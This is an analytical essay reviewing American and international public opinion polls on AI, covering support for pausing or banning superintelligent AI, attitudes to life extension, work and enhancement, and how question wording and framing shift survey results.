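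Similar questions can produce different results, even from the same pollster. In early May 2026, 71% of YouGov's respondents said AI was moving too fast. About three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar question, and 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly, so the total must have been below 71%. Public opinion rarely moves several points in three weeks without a major event, so the difference is more likely due to chance or wording.

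Repeated questions give a better idea of change, although they measure feelings about AI in general and not support for slowing or banning it.

| Repeated question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News) | 56%, two years before | 63%, December 2025 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026; 53%, September 2026 |
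| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, August 2026 |

All four measures rose, with the largest increases in the Rutgers survey and the Quinnipiac question about harm. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) also linked the harm question to fears about jobs and education. Rutgers reported that attitudes had shifted along party lines since late 2024, when 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. The growing anger may therefore be uneven across the parties.

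Opinion has not moved steadily in one direction since 2023. Gallup (2026), in a repeated survey on business and AI with Bentley University, found that Americans' attitudes towards AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, most of all among young adults. Fox News found growing worry over part of the same period. Perhaps people became more comfortable with AI at work while worrying more about where it was heading. In March, a CBS News (2026) survey of 2,500 adults found that more people still wanted government to restrict AI than to promote it.

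In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points before the spring of 2026, then stayed about the same through the summer and the warnings of September. It would probably have risen further if those warnings had frightened many people for the first time. But the question was about daily life, and people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting daily life to get worse. Quinnipiac's question about survival would be a better measure if the pollster asked it again.

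### How much do voters care?

In an early-summer poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026) reported that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

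If 27% expected AI to end humanity and 25% expected this without making AI a top issue, then about 2% both expected it and made AI a top issue. Expecting extinction apparently made almost no difference to how people ranked AI, since roughly 7% of those who expected it made AI a top issue ($2/27$), compared with about 5% of everyone else ($4/73$).

It is probably too harsh to say that these respondents don't care about AI. They could list only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent may choose prices and housing while still being afraid of AI. Some may also doubt that voting would help. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI and only 23% expected something to prevent it. Fortune quoted a truck driver in Minnesota who feared for his job and brought up the film *Terminator*, but felt he could do nothing to control AI. Others may have called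 extinction likely without believing it, since people who believed it would presumably try to do something about it.

Voters who want to act on their fears about AI have no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI. This may discourage people from basing their vote on AI, but a party could also gain support by taking a clear position.

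The Argument's poll came before the September warnings, so the 6% may have risen since. AI featured prominently in the midterm campaigns, largely through opposition to data centres. That opposition is a poor measure of concern about superintelligent AI, because many people who would oppose a nearby data centre over noise or electricity bills have no view on how intelligent AI should become.

### Opinion outside the United States

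These polls all covered Americans, but a ban would need support in other countries to work. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements against developing superintelligence anywhere.

People in some Asian countries are much less worried about AI in general than Americans are. In the survey of 25 countries by Poushter and colleagues, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pickering and colleagues likewise found that people in Japan reacted more mildly than people in Britain to AI making decisions for politicians. South Koreans who enjoy using AI might still oppose building a system smarter than all humans, but a campaign against it would start with less public concern about AI in South Korea than in the United States.

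However, people outside the United States also want caution. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, people preferred rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation by roughly 60% to 40%. Those rules did not concern superintelligent AI. People might well be more cautious about superintelligent AI because its risks are greater, but they might also be less willing to give it up if they thought a rival country would build it first.

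## Would people want a world transformed by AI if it went well?

People may oppose building superintelligent AI because they dislike the world it would bring, or they may like that world but expect the attempt to end badly. Most polls can't be used to separate these two groups, because their questions are about AI as it might really turn out. Questions that promise a good outcome are better for this, since anyone who still says no when health or wealth is guaranteed presumably objects to something about that world itself.

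### Small surveys about big wishes

Starting in early 2025, leogao used an online polling company to ask Americans a series of such questions, surveying 200 to 500 people at a time. *My hobby* doesn't name the company because its terms forbid customers from publishing results under its name, so outsiders can't check how it finds its respondents.

| Proposal | In favour | Against | Everyone else |
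|---|---|---|---|
| Living forever in perfect health and youth | 66% | 14% | 20% |
| Freedom to work only on what one likes, while robots do the rest | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Cognitive enhancement for all | 42% | 19% | 39% |
| Ten times the income for everyone | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| Plenty for everyone, conjured up by magic | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Colonising space | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| Preservation after death, then revival and endless life | 27% | 46% | 27% |
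| Cheap, painless and safe changes to one's appearance | 23% | 37% | 40% |
| Building AI that keeps improving itself | 12% | 69% | 19% |
| Building superintelligent AI | 6% | 75% | 19% |

Majorities supported only living forever and freedom from necessary work, and opposed only the two kinds of AI. On most of the other proposals, a large share of people took neither side, which is reasonable when they are asked without warning about things like space colonies.

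The question about superintelligent AI came with no promise of success, and leogao didn't ask whether people would build it if it would safely free them from work. The gap between 51% and 6% therefore doesn't show that people want what superintelligent AI could provide and fear only the process of getting there. Fear of the process was common in these surveys, though. Some 57% worried about losing control of AI, about as many as worried about jobs and wages (56%) but fewer than worried about misinformation and deepfakes (70%).

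Many of the 75% were also judging something they didn't expect to exist. In mid-2025, only 25% of respondents thought superhuman AI would ever be possible, and about half a year later a survey by leogao found 35%. If the samples are comparable, at least 40% of Americans called superintelligent AI a bad idea without believing it could be built ($75 - 35 = 40$). Some of them were probably expressing distaste for the whole project more than predicting what it would do.

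The result for self-improving AI also suggests that people were reacting partly to the words. Its support was twice that of superintelligent AI (12% versus 6%), perhaps because "improving" sounds nicer than "superintelligent". People who had thought it through should like self-improving AI no better, because it is one of the main ways researchers expect superintelligent AI to arise. With 200 people per question, the margin of error for the difference is 5.6 points, so the gap is probably real but could be very small.

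### Why would anyone turn down plenty?

The 51% support for freedom from necessary work shocked leogao, who had expected more than 80%. The original question asked whether the world would be better or worse if everyone could work on whatever they wanted, for as long as they wanted, and still live well, while robots did anything nobody wanted to do. leogao suspected that the robots had reminded people of AI taking jobs, and wrote a second version in which magic produced the goods and nobody lost anything. Support fell to 38%. A third version asked instead whether it would be good if everyone earned ten times as much after inflation, and support was 39%.

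Some people say no to a hypothetical because they don't believe it could happen. This could explain part of the opposition to magic, since opposition fell from 34% to 19% when leogao replaced magic with higher incomes. But support barely moved, even though rich countries have already experienced tenfold income growth over the past two centuries. Living forever is about as unbelievable as magic, yet it was the most popular proposal.

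Others may value work for its own sake. One reader of *My hobby* guessed that people expect moral decay if nobody has to do anything unpleasant. The question about incomes left everyone's job unchanged, yet support was 12 points lower than for the original proposal. It should have been higher if fear of losing work had reduced support for the original. Opposition was also 6 points lower, which fits the theory, but that difference could easily be chance unless the samples were close to 500.

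Suspicion of a catch fits the results better. The magic version included a reassurance that the goods weren't taken from anyone, and it did worse than the original. Such a reassurance may make people more suspicious. Only 14% of respondents thought society was heading in a positive direction, so it wouldn't be surprising if they distrusted a promise of plenty for all.

The question about living forever told people they could change their minds at any time if they got bored, which gave them some protection against hidden downsides. (leogao had wanted to say that they could die at any time, but the polling company objected.) A respondent who votes for a world without necessary work has no such way out if it turns out to be miserable.

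That question also asked what people wanted for themselves, while the question about work asked whether the *world* would be better, which prompts people to think about what others would do with the free time. When leogao asked whether greatly extending healthy life should be a top priority for humanity, 35% said yes and 35% said no. That is much lower than 66%, but "top priority" is a demanding standard, and people can want something for themselves without ranking it above ending hunger.

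Offering people a personal benefit isn't enough to make a proposal popular either. Only 27% wanted to be preserved after death, even though they would live forever once revived. But they would have to die first and would wake up decades later without most of the people they knew.

Respondents who worried about people living forever mostly mentioned overpopulation and inequality. leogao therefore asked the question again with both problems solved, and the answers hardly changed. leogao suspects that the stated worries weren't the real ones. Respondents may also have doubted that the problems would be solved, or they may have been thinking only about their own lives, in which case overpopulation would never have affected their answers.

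Overall, the variants give more support to the explanation that people suspect a catch than to the explanation that they love work. They don't show whether it matters if the question is about "you" or "the world". A survey would settle that fairly cheaply by offering half the sample a benefit personally and the other half the same benefit as a change for everyone.

### How long do people want to live?

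Larger surveys of life extension have produced very different answers, mostly because they described different outcomes. For *Living to 120 and Beyond*, Pew Research Center telephoned 2,012 American adults in spring 2013 and asked whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let people live to at least 120. Of those surveyed, 56% said no. Pew was deliberately vague about how healthy people would be at 120, so many respondents may have pictured several extra decades in a nursing home.

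In the same survey, 56% said they would refuse the treatments themselves, and nearly as many (51%) thought much longer lives would be bad for society, so there is little sign that people want long lives for themselves but not for everyone. Yet 68% expected most other people to accept the treatments. Two-thirds thought that only the wealthy would have access in practice, and as many thought that longer lives would strain natural resources.

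Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, tested whether people would want to live longer if they stayed healthy. They asked 1,000 people whether they would like to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely. About 65% chose 85 when promised a youthful mind or a youthful body, but not both. When promised both, only 20% chose 85, and 42% wanted to live indefinitely.

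That contrast probably exaggerates the effect of health, because a young mind in a failing body is worse than what most people imagine when a survey says nothing about health. In a second survey of 1,500 people by Donner and colleagues, 57% wanted to reach 120 with no guarantee of health, and 74% wanted to if health was guaranteed. That 17-point difference is still large, but much smaller than the 45 points in the first survey. The paper also argues for more spending on research into ageing, and one of its authors belonged to the Health Extension Foundation.

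Most people outside these American samples don't want to live forever, even in perfect health. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions how long they would like to live. The median answer was 90 years if they aged normally, the same as in Pew's survey, and 120 if they could take a magic pill that kept them young forever. With the pill, 29% wrote "forever". In *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, about 26% chose to live indefinitely.

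The answer options explain much of the gap between these figures and leogao's 66%. People who would like to reach 150 could write "150" in Hornsey and colleagues' survey. In leogao's survey, they could answer only yes, no or not sure, and were promised that they could change their minds, so the sensible answer was yes. The 66% is therefore better evidence that people want control over when their lives end than that they want to live for a million years.

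Hornsey and colleagues found similar moderation about other good things. More than a third of people chose complete health when they could have any level, but fewer than one in ten chose a life of only happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, even though the scale shown to participants ran up to 160 and they could write any number. People in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan chose more moderate ideals than people in Australia, Chile, Peru, Russia and the United States. The researchers attribute this difference to philosophical traditions in which good and bad experiences depend on each other.

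The national figures are rough, however. In a second study covering 27 countries, the median American wanted 250 years with the pill, up from 150 in the first study, while the Chinese median fell from about 200 to 120. Opinion probably didn't change that much. A few people switching between "150" and "forever" can move the median a long way when a country's sample has only about 200 people.

If this moderation is common, it could explain some of the lukewarm answers about a transformed world. A person may be content with the prospect of somewhat more money and a somewhat longer life, and not want ten times the income.

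People may also find longer lives less appealing if they mean a smaller population. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a survey in which 198 British people chose between imaginary worlds. 69% preferred a world of 2 million people living for 100 years to one of 64 million living for 75. The preference began to shift towards larger populations once lives reached about 150 years.

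### Cures and upgrades

Americans are much less keen on improving healthy minds than on curing sick ones. In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, only 13% thought widespread use of brain chips to process information more quickly and accurately would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad and 31% weren't sure. The survey covered 10,260 adults in November 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology*, so sampling error is not a concern.

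Most people favoured the same technology as a treatment. Brain implants to help paralysed people move had 77% support, and implants for mental decline in old age had 64%. But 63% agreed that using implants as an upgrade "is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross", including 81% of highly religious people and 50% of the least religious.

leogao's 42% for cognitive enhancement is about three times Pew's 13%. Surgery is one likely reason, since 53% of Pew's respondents said they would find the chips more acceptable without it. Another is that leogao offered the enhancement to everyone, whereas 57% of Pew Research Center's respondents expected the chips to widen the gap between rich and poor. Pew also found that 59% would find them more acceptable if people could switch the effects on and off. As with living forever, a way out seems to make a strange offer more attractive.

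Pew found only a modest difference between the share of people who would want a chip implant themselves (20%) and the share who thought the chips would be good for society (13%). Six in ten expected that most people would feel pressure to get an implant if the chips became widespread, so even people who didn't want to stop others from getting one had a reason to object.

### Life without necessary work

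For half a century the General Social Survey, a large American survey run from the University of Chicago, has asked people whether they would go on working if they had enough money to live as comfortably as they liked. The following shares are based on the counts in its *richwork* data and include only people who chose one of the two answers.

| Year | Would continue to work | Would stop |
|---|---|---|
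| 1973 | 69% | 31% |
| 1980 | 77% | 23% |
| 2018 | 72% | 28% |
| 2021 | 62% | 38% |
| 2024 | 65% | 35% |

The fall between 2018 and 2021 may reflect the pandemic, but the survey also moved largely from face-to-face interviews to the web at that time. People may find it easier to say online than to an interviewer that they would rather not work. A clear majority still say they would continue working.

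Brookings' *Money alone doesn't buy happiness, work does* (2018) takes this majority as evidence that people get more from work than pay. PLANSPONSOR's *Work Not Just About the Paycheck* (2014) reports a commercial poll by the recruitment firm CareerBuilder that supports that reading. In the poll, 51% said they would keep working even if they didn't need the money. Of those, 77% said they would be bored otherwise, and 76% said work gave them a sense of purpose.

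But many people say they would be willing to leave their current job if they kept their income. In *On Paying Workers to Stop Working*, Pelc asked 2,455 Americans in January 2022 how willing they would be to stop working at their current job in exchange for a monthly cheque. When the cheque matched their full salary, the average answer was 6.8 out of 10. Pelc later asked 3,145 people how likely they would be to join a government programme that paid their current income for life if they stopped doing their current job. The average answer was 6.3 out of 10.

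These results are compatible with the General Social Survey, because people can leave a job without giving up work. In the CareerBuilder poll, 51% would keep working but only 30% would keep their current job. The world that leogao described should suit people who want to work but not in their current job, because everyone could choose their own work. That makes it harder to understand why 25% opposed it. They may have trusted themselves but not other people with such freedom, or doubted that work would feel worthwhile once robots could do everything necessary.

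The source of the money matters a little. In the January survey, people were about half a point less willing to stop working when Pelc said the cheque would come from the government than when he named no source. In the later sample, a lottery prize that replaced their income scored 0.24 points higher than the government programme. If AI ended the need for most work, people would probably depend on payments from a government or an AI company, neither of which is as appealing as a lottery prize.

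When asked what should happen if AI replaces jobs, Americans also leaned towards a government guarantee of a job over a basic income paid to everyone, according to Ramamurti in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. People who had voted for both Biden and Harris were more inclined towards a basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and nonvoters preferred guaranteed jobs. But if people want work because it makes them feel needed, a guaranteed job that an AI system could do better might not give them that feeling.

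### What people hope AI will do

People can also describe a good future themselves instead of judging one a pollster wrote. In December 2025, Anthropic invited users of its chatbot Claude to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" and followed up on the answers. Claude then sorted each person's main hope into one category.

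Most of the wishes in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* were fairly modest, even though respondents could wish for anything. The largest group, 19%, wanted to do better work, with AI handling the routine parts. Another 11% wanted more time for family, friends and leisure, and 10% wanted financial independence. Only 9% mainly hoped that AI would transform society, for example by curing diseases or ending poverty. This group often talked about health, in many cases because they had lost relatives or lived with an illness.

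The other 91% may still want a transformed world. The question asked what AI would do "for you", so someone who hoped for both a cure for cancer and help with email had reason to mention the email. The participants also already used Claude and were willing to be interviewed by it. Two-thirds viewed AI positively, a much larger share than in recent polls of the American public.

Anthropic (2026) also surveyed the public, including people who don't use AI. YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's came first (48%), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%), then technological progress and making life easier in general (23% each). If people had picked at random, about 18% ($3/17$) would have chosen each item, so only slightly more people chose technological progress than would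 have by chance. Therapy and relief from loneliness came near the bottom.

Anthropic sells AI and would benefit from showing that people have high hopes for it, but the ranking is consistent with Pew's results on brain implants. People want AI to remove particular kinds of suffering. A list of hopes can't measure how much they would give up or risk for a cure, because they can choose one without giving anything up. In the same survey, 64% worried that AI would displace jobs.

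### Twelve futures to choose from

Very few surveys have asked people to compare whole futures, including who would be in charge. One exception is the survey that accompanied the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which describes twelve possible futures. In one, an AI openly runs society as a benevolent dictator, with strict rules that most people welcome. In another, an AI protects humanity so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. In a third, humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce technology and wealth. Other futures have no superintelligent AI, or no surviving humans.

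Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, published the answers of the first 14,866 people. Besides choosing among the twelve futures, they said whether they wanted superintelligent AI, who should control it and whether life should spread into the cosmos. This format has an advantage over asking about one benefit at a time, because a respondent who likes the idea of plenty also has to consider whether an AI ruler, a human government or nobody in particular would be in charge of it.

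The respondents were self-selected. They had come across the book or the website of the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped found, and cared enough about superintelligent AI to answer questions about it. Weighting could not have corrected this, because they differed from the public in their interest in the subject.

Nor does the large number of responses help. Suppose that a quarter of the public wanted superintelligent AI and that these people were three times as likely as everyone else to take part. The survey would then show

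$$\frac{3 \times 0.25}{3 \times 0.25 + 0.75} = 0.5$$

or 50% support, and collecting a million more responses in the same way would leave the figure where it was. The three-to-one ratio is invented, and the true one is unknown. The bias could also run the other way, if people who fear superintelligent AI were keener to answer. Tegmark also displayed the results so far on the page that invited visitors to take the survey, so later participants could see which futures were popular before they chose their own.

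## How much do wording and information change the answers?

In April 2023, YouGov tested whether wording changes people's views on pausing AI development. More than 1,000 technology leaders had just signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on certain large AI systems. YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 US adult citizens to read one of three introductions, then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

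| What respondents read first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| The leaders' call for a pause and their fears | 61% | 19% |
| The same, plus critics who said the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |

With about 333 people per version, the margin of error for the largest difference, 4 points, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{333} + \frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{333}} = 0.075$$

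or 7.5 points. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. That may be right, but the data are also compatible with the leaders' letter raising support by as much as 11 points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points, YouGov would have needed about 2,400 people per version.

YouGov had also asked the version with the leaders' fears earlier that month, in a poll of 20,810 adults, and 69% supported a pause. That is 8 points higher than for the same wording in the second poll, and the margin of error for this difference is about 5 points. During the first poll, the letter was fresher news, and respondents had just been thinking about AI becoming more intelligent than people. Respondents in the second poll had first considered nine ways humanity might end, which may have made a pause in AI research seem less urgent. Timing and earlier questions can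 evidently matter at least as much as wording.

But the changes between the two polls hardly affected concern about AI ending the human race, which was 46% in both.

In the second poll, people also expressed more concern when a question named a specific danger. Only 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. This is illogical, because anyone worried that nuclear war will end humanity should also worry that humanity will end. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. A poll that describes a vivid AI catastrophe may therefore find more concern than one that asks about the future in general.

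Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults about the pause later that April. It told them that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, without giving the number, and that others disagreed. It found that 51% supported the pause, 25% opposed it, and 20% chose a neutral answer. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause, compared with 75% in the YouGov version that mentioned critics. The more neutral wording may explain part of this gap, but Rethink Priorities also recruited its respondents differently and offered different answer options.

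In another comparison from 2023, 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development whether the question was short or detailed, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The share who wanted to speed it up was 8% with the short question and 15% with the detailed one. The extra detail apparently helped some undecided people choose faster development.

AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, so these results are mainly useful for showing the effect of wording. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey from summer 2025, found that 67% favoured pausing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, while 16% were opposed. The 64% that the Future of Life Institute reported that autumn came from another wording. Support for a pause has ranged from about half to two-thirds when people can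 only accept or reject it. It was lower in the Politico and Quinnipiac polls, which offered another option.

### What is the alternative?

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll shows how much answers can depend on the alternative offered. Voters chose between a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's and one other policy.

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
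|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when the alternative changed. The institute found a smaller effect for local data centres. Support for banning them was 57% when the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was to allow them but require their AI systems to follow safety rules.

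The institute may have asked the same voters both versions, so this isn't necessarily a split-sample experiment, but a 42-point difference is far too large to be due to chance. Voters needn't have been confused, since someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban in one question and reject it in the other. At least 42% of voters seem to have preferred a ban to no regulation but not to standards ($63 - 21 = 42$).

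The descriptions of the alternatives probably contributed as well. The mandatory standards would prevent AI from being used to make bioweapons or from escaping human control, while the no-regulation option left users responsible for any illegal activity. The rules for data centres also included help for workers to retrain. A plainer description of the same standards might have drawn fewer voters away from the ban.

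When the institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight different ways, support ranged from 59% to 78%. A majority favored it each time, so a politician could conclude that most people support oversight without knowing which question was fairest. Support for the ban, however, ranges from a large majority to a small minority depending on the question.

### Hopeful frames, frightening frames and the name of the technology

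A frame presents an issue from a particular angle, such as its hopes or its dangers. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested two frames common in news about AI. The researchers surveyed 1,936 US adults from a probability panel in March 2020. One group read a "social progress" frame, in which some people say AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" frame, in which some people say AI will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both, and a fourth read neither.

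The researchers then measured support, on a scale from 0 to 4, for developing AI, funding research on it and not banning it. Support averaged 2.59 with the hopeful frame, 2.41 with the frightening one, 2.55 with both and 2.50 with neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening frames was statistically significant.

Bingaman and colleagues report that difference as 0.17 standard deviations, which is hard to compare with a poll result. Suppose that opinion follows a bell curve and that exactly half of people support AI. Moving everyone up by 0.17 standard deviations would then raise support to

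$$\Phi(0.17) = 0.57$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The effect is therefore worth about 7 percentage points, even though one of the frames mentions the end of humanity. The frames were only a sentence long, however, and all four groups had already read a definition that mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves". That definition may have sounded ominous enough to weaken the contrast.

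Pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful frame with images of the virtual assistants Siri and Alexa. It was lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the frightening frame with images of killer robots from films.

Critics of AI coverage often object to human-like language, such as writing that a chatbot "thinks". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language affects readers' views. In the main part of the experiment, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems. The researchers edited the texts so that some readers were told that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", and others that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

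Human-like language made little or no difference on 12 of the 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI, and the result on the other was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could still build up over years of reading such language. But the experiment makes it less likely that a pollster could change a result much just by making an AI system sound more like a person.

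The name of the technology also seems to matter little. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They randomly assigned respondents to questions about "AI", "robots" or both, and 83% agreed that the technology needs careful management, with no significant difference between the terms. GovAI reported that agreement had risen to 91% by 2023.

The terms did change what people had in mind. In another experiment in the survey, respondents picked different products depending on whether the question asked about AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. They could still agree on careful management because hardly anyone would oppose it. Support for a more divisive proposal might depend more on the term used. For example, support for developing AI that can do nearly all human work was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale than support for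 developing AI in general. That result compares the same people's answers to two questions about different kinds of AI, so the gap is not purely an effect of wording.

Similar answers to different wordings can also mean that people ignored part of the question. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, with a randomly chosen period of 10, 20 or 50 years, or no period. The answers did not differ detectably. An economist would expect very different effects after 10 and 50 years, so many respondents were probably giving their general feeling about AI and jobs.

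### What do people take "AI" to mean?

Two polls from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Ipsos found that 42% of Americans agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence" have more benefits than drawbacks, while 41% disagreed. Pew found that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned.

Ipsos asked about "products and services", which brings to mind things that people choose to use, such as a translation app. Pew asked about growing use in daily life, which also includes AI that other people use on them. Pew also asked about feelings, whereas Ipsos asked for a judgement about benefits. Ipsos gave respondents a favourable statement to agree with, which tends to increase agreement, while Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited.

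A later Ipsos survey, reported in *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, helps rule out the pollster as the explanation. Asked about AI's impact on society, 35% of respondents called it negative, 10% called it positive, and most called it mixed. That is much closer to Pew's result than to the even split over products and services.

For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 US adults on 30 October 2025, and an AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured. Most thought of tools such as ChatGPT, while others thought of virtual assistants, fitness trackers or something futuristic. The bigger division was between people who considered only AI's effects on individuals and the 36% who also considered its effects on society.

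| What respondents considered | More benefits | More drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 31% | 39% |
| All respondents | 50% | 20% |

Second Raven says that people's answers depended entirely on what they were thinking about, but its interviews can't establish that. Respondents answered first and explained afterwards, so someone who already disliked AI would naturally mention job losses, and someone who liked it would mention the time it saves. To test whether what people are thinking about shapes their answers, a pollster could ask a random half of the sample about AI's effects on them and the other half about its effects on the country.

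The replication also found less disagreement than the original Ipsos poll (20% compared with 41%), even though the statement was the same. Differences in the samples or answer options must account for much of that gap, which is larger than most of the wording effects in the experiments.

Still, other surveys support the idea that people worry more about society than about individuals. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 US adults, 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). Although society consists largely of average Americans, perhaps the word "society" makes people think of elections, the job market or who holds power, and these can go wrong even while most people's daily lives seem fine.

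Questions about rule by AI are about society, not personal use, so a person who finds a chatbot helpful may give AI a good rating in one survey and reject an AI lawmaker in another without changing their mind.

Explaining AI also changes how people picture it. In a pilot study with 250 participants, FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested five one-sentence definitions of AI as a way of finding patterns in data. About a fifth of participants said the definition had changed their understanding, and the two most effective definitions made people less likely to focus on AI as a conscious being. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked respondents to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Comparing the opinions of respondents who named a chatbot with those of respondents who named a robot would be a simple way to check how much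 these pictures matter.

### Where do the people in the middle come from?

Negative views of AI led in all five surveys that Roser compared, but by very different margins. The table shows figures from four of the five organisations. The Annenberg figures come from an earlier survey in the same series, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. Semafor reported Gallup's figure for negative views.

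| Survey | Negative | Positive | Neither | Negative share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 52% | 9% | 39% | 85% |
| Gallup and Bentley University | nearly 40% | 9% | just over 50% | about 80% |
| Annenberg | 42% | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Quinnipiac | 55% | 34% | 11% | 62% |

The negative share, in the last column, is lowest in Quinnipiac's poll, which left the fewest people in the middle. This suggests that people with mildly positive views of AI are especially likely to choose a middle answer when they can, because the share would be about the same in every survey if middle answers attracted supporters and critics equally. The questions also differed in other ways, so confirming this would require a split-sample experiment.

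Two polls from early 2023 fit this explanation. When Monmouth University asked whether AI would do more good or harm, 9% said more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts. Rethink Priorities offered more gradations of good and harm, and 48% leaned towards good, 31% leaned towards harm and 19% were neutral. Most of the additional optimists seem to be people who would have answered "equal amounts" in Monmouth's poll. But Monmouth also described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and Rethink Priorities was unsure what caused the difference.

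Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative, regardless of how a middle answer affects the results. In the October 2026 Ipsos survey that Roser included, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

Eileen Yam of Pew told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" on some AI questions. Pew reverses the order of many answer scales for some respondents, so any tendency to pick the first answer should roughly cancel out.

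Events can matter more than wording. Pew Research Center found that 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, when its question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition. The share was 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That 14-point rise in a year is twice the estimated effect of the hopeful and frightening frames.

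### What a few paragraphs of argument do

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on political arguments about AI, which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Fewer than a quarter of the control group knew that systems like ChatGPT work by prediction, and most expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

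Everyone outside the control group read one of three invented political statements, each three paragraphs long. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and the balanced one combined both. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI.

| Statement | Change in demand for intervention | Change in mentions of job losses |
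|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

Roughly 2,700 people read each statement, so the margin of error for a difference from the control group is about 2.4 points. Even the smallest of these effects is barely large enough to detect. An experiment as small as YouGov's would probably have missed all of them except the 12.1-point rise in mentions of job losses.

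The balanced statement raised demand for intervention by 4 points. If the good and bad news had influenced people equally, the increase would have been about 2 points, halfway between the other two effects. The larger increase suggests that bad news has more influence, although chance could explain the difference. A pollster who presents both sides may therefore still push people towards caution.

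The statements reduced disagreement. People who already thought well of these technologies reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and people who thought badly of them reacted more to the optimistic one. This would make sense if many people had heard mostly one side before.

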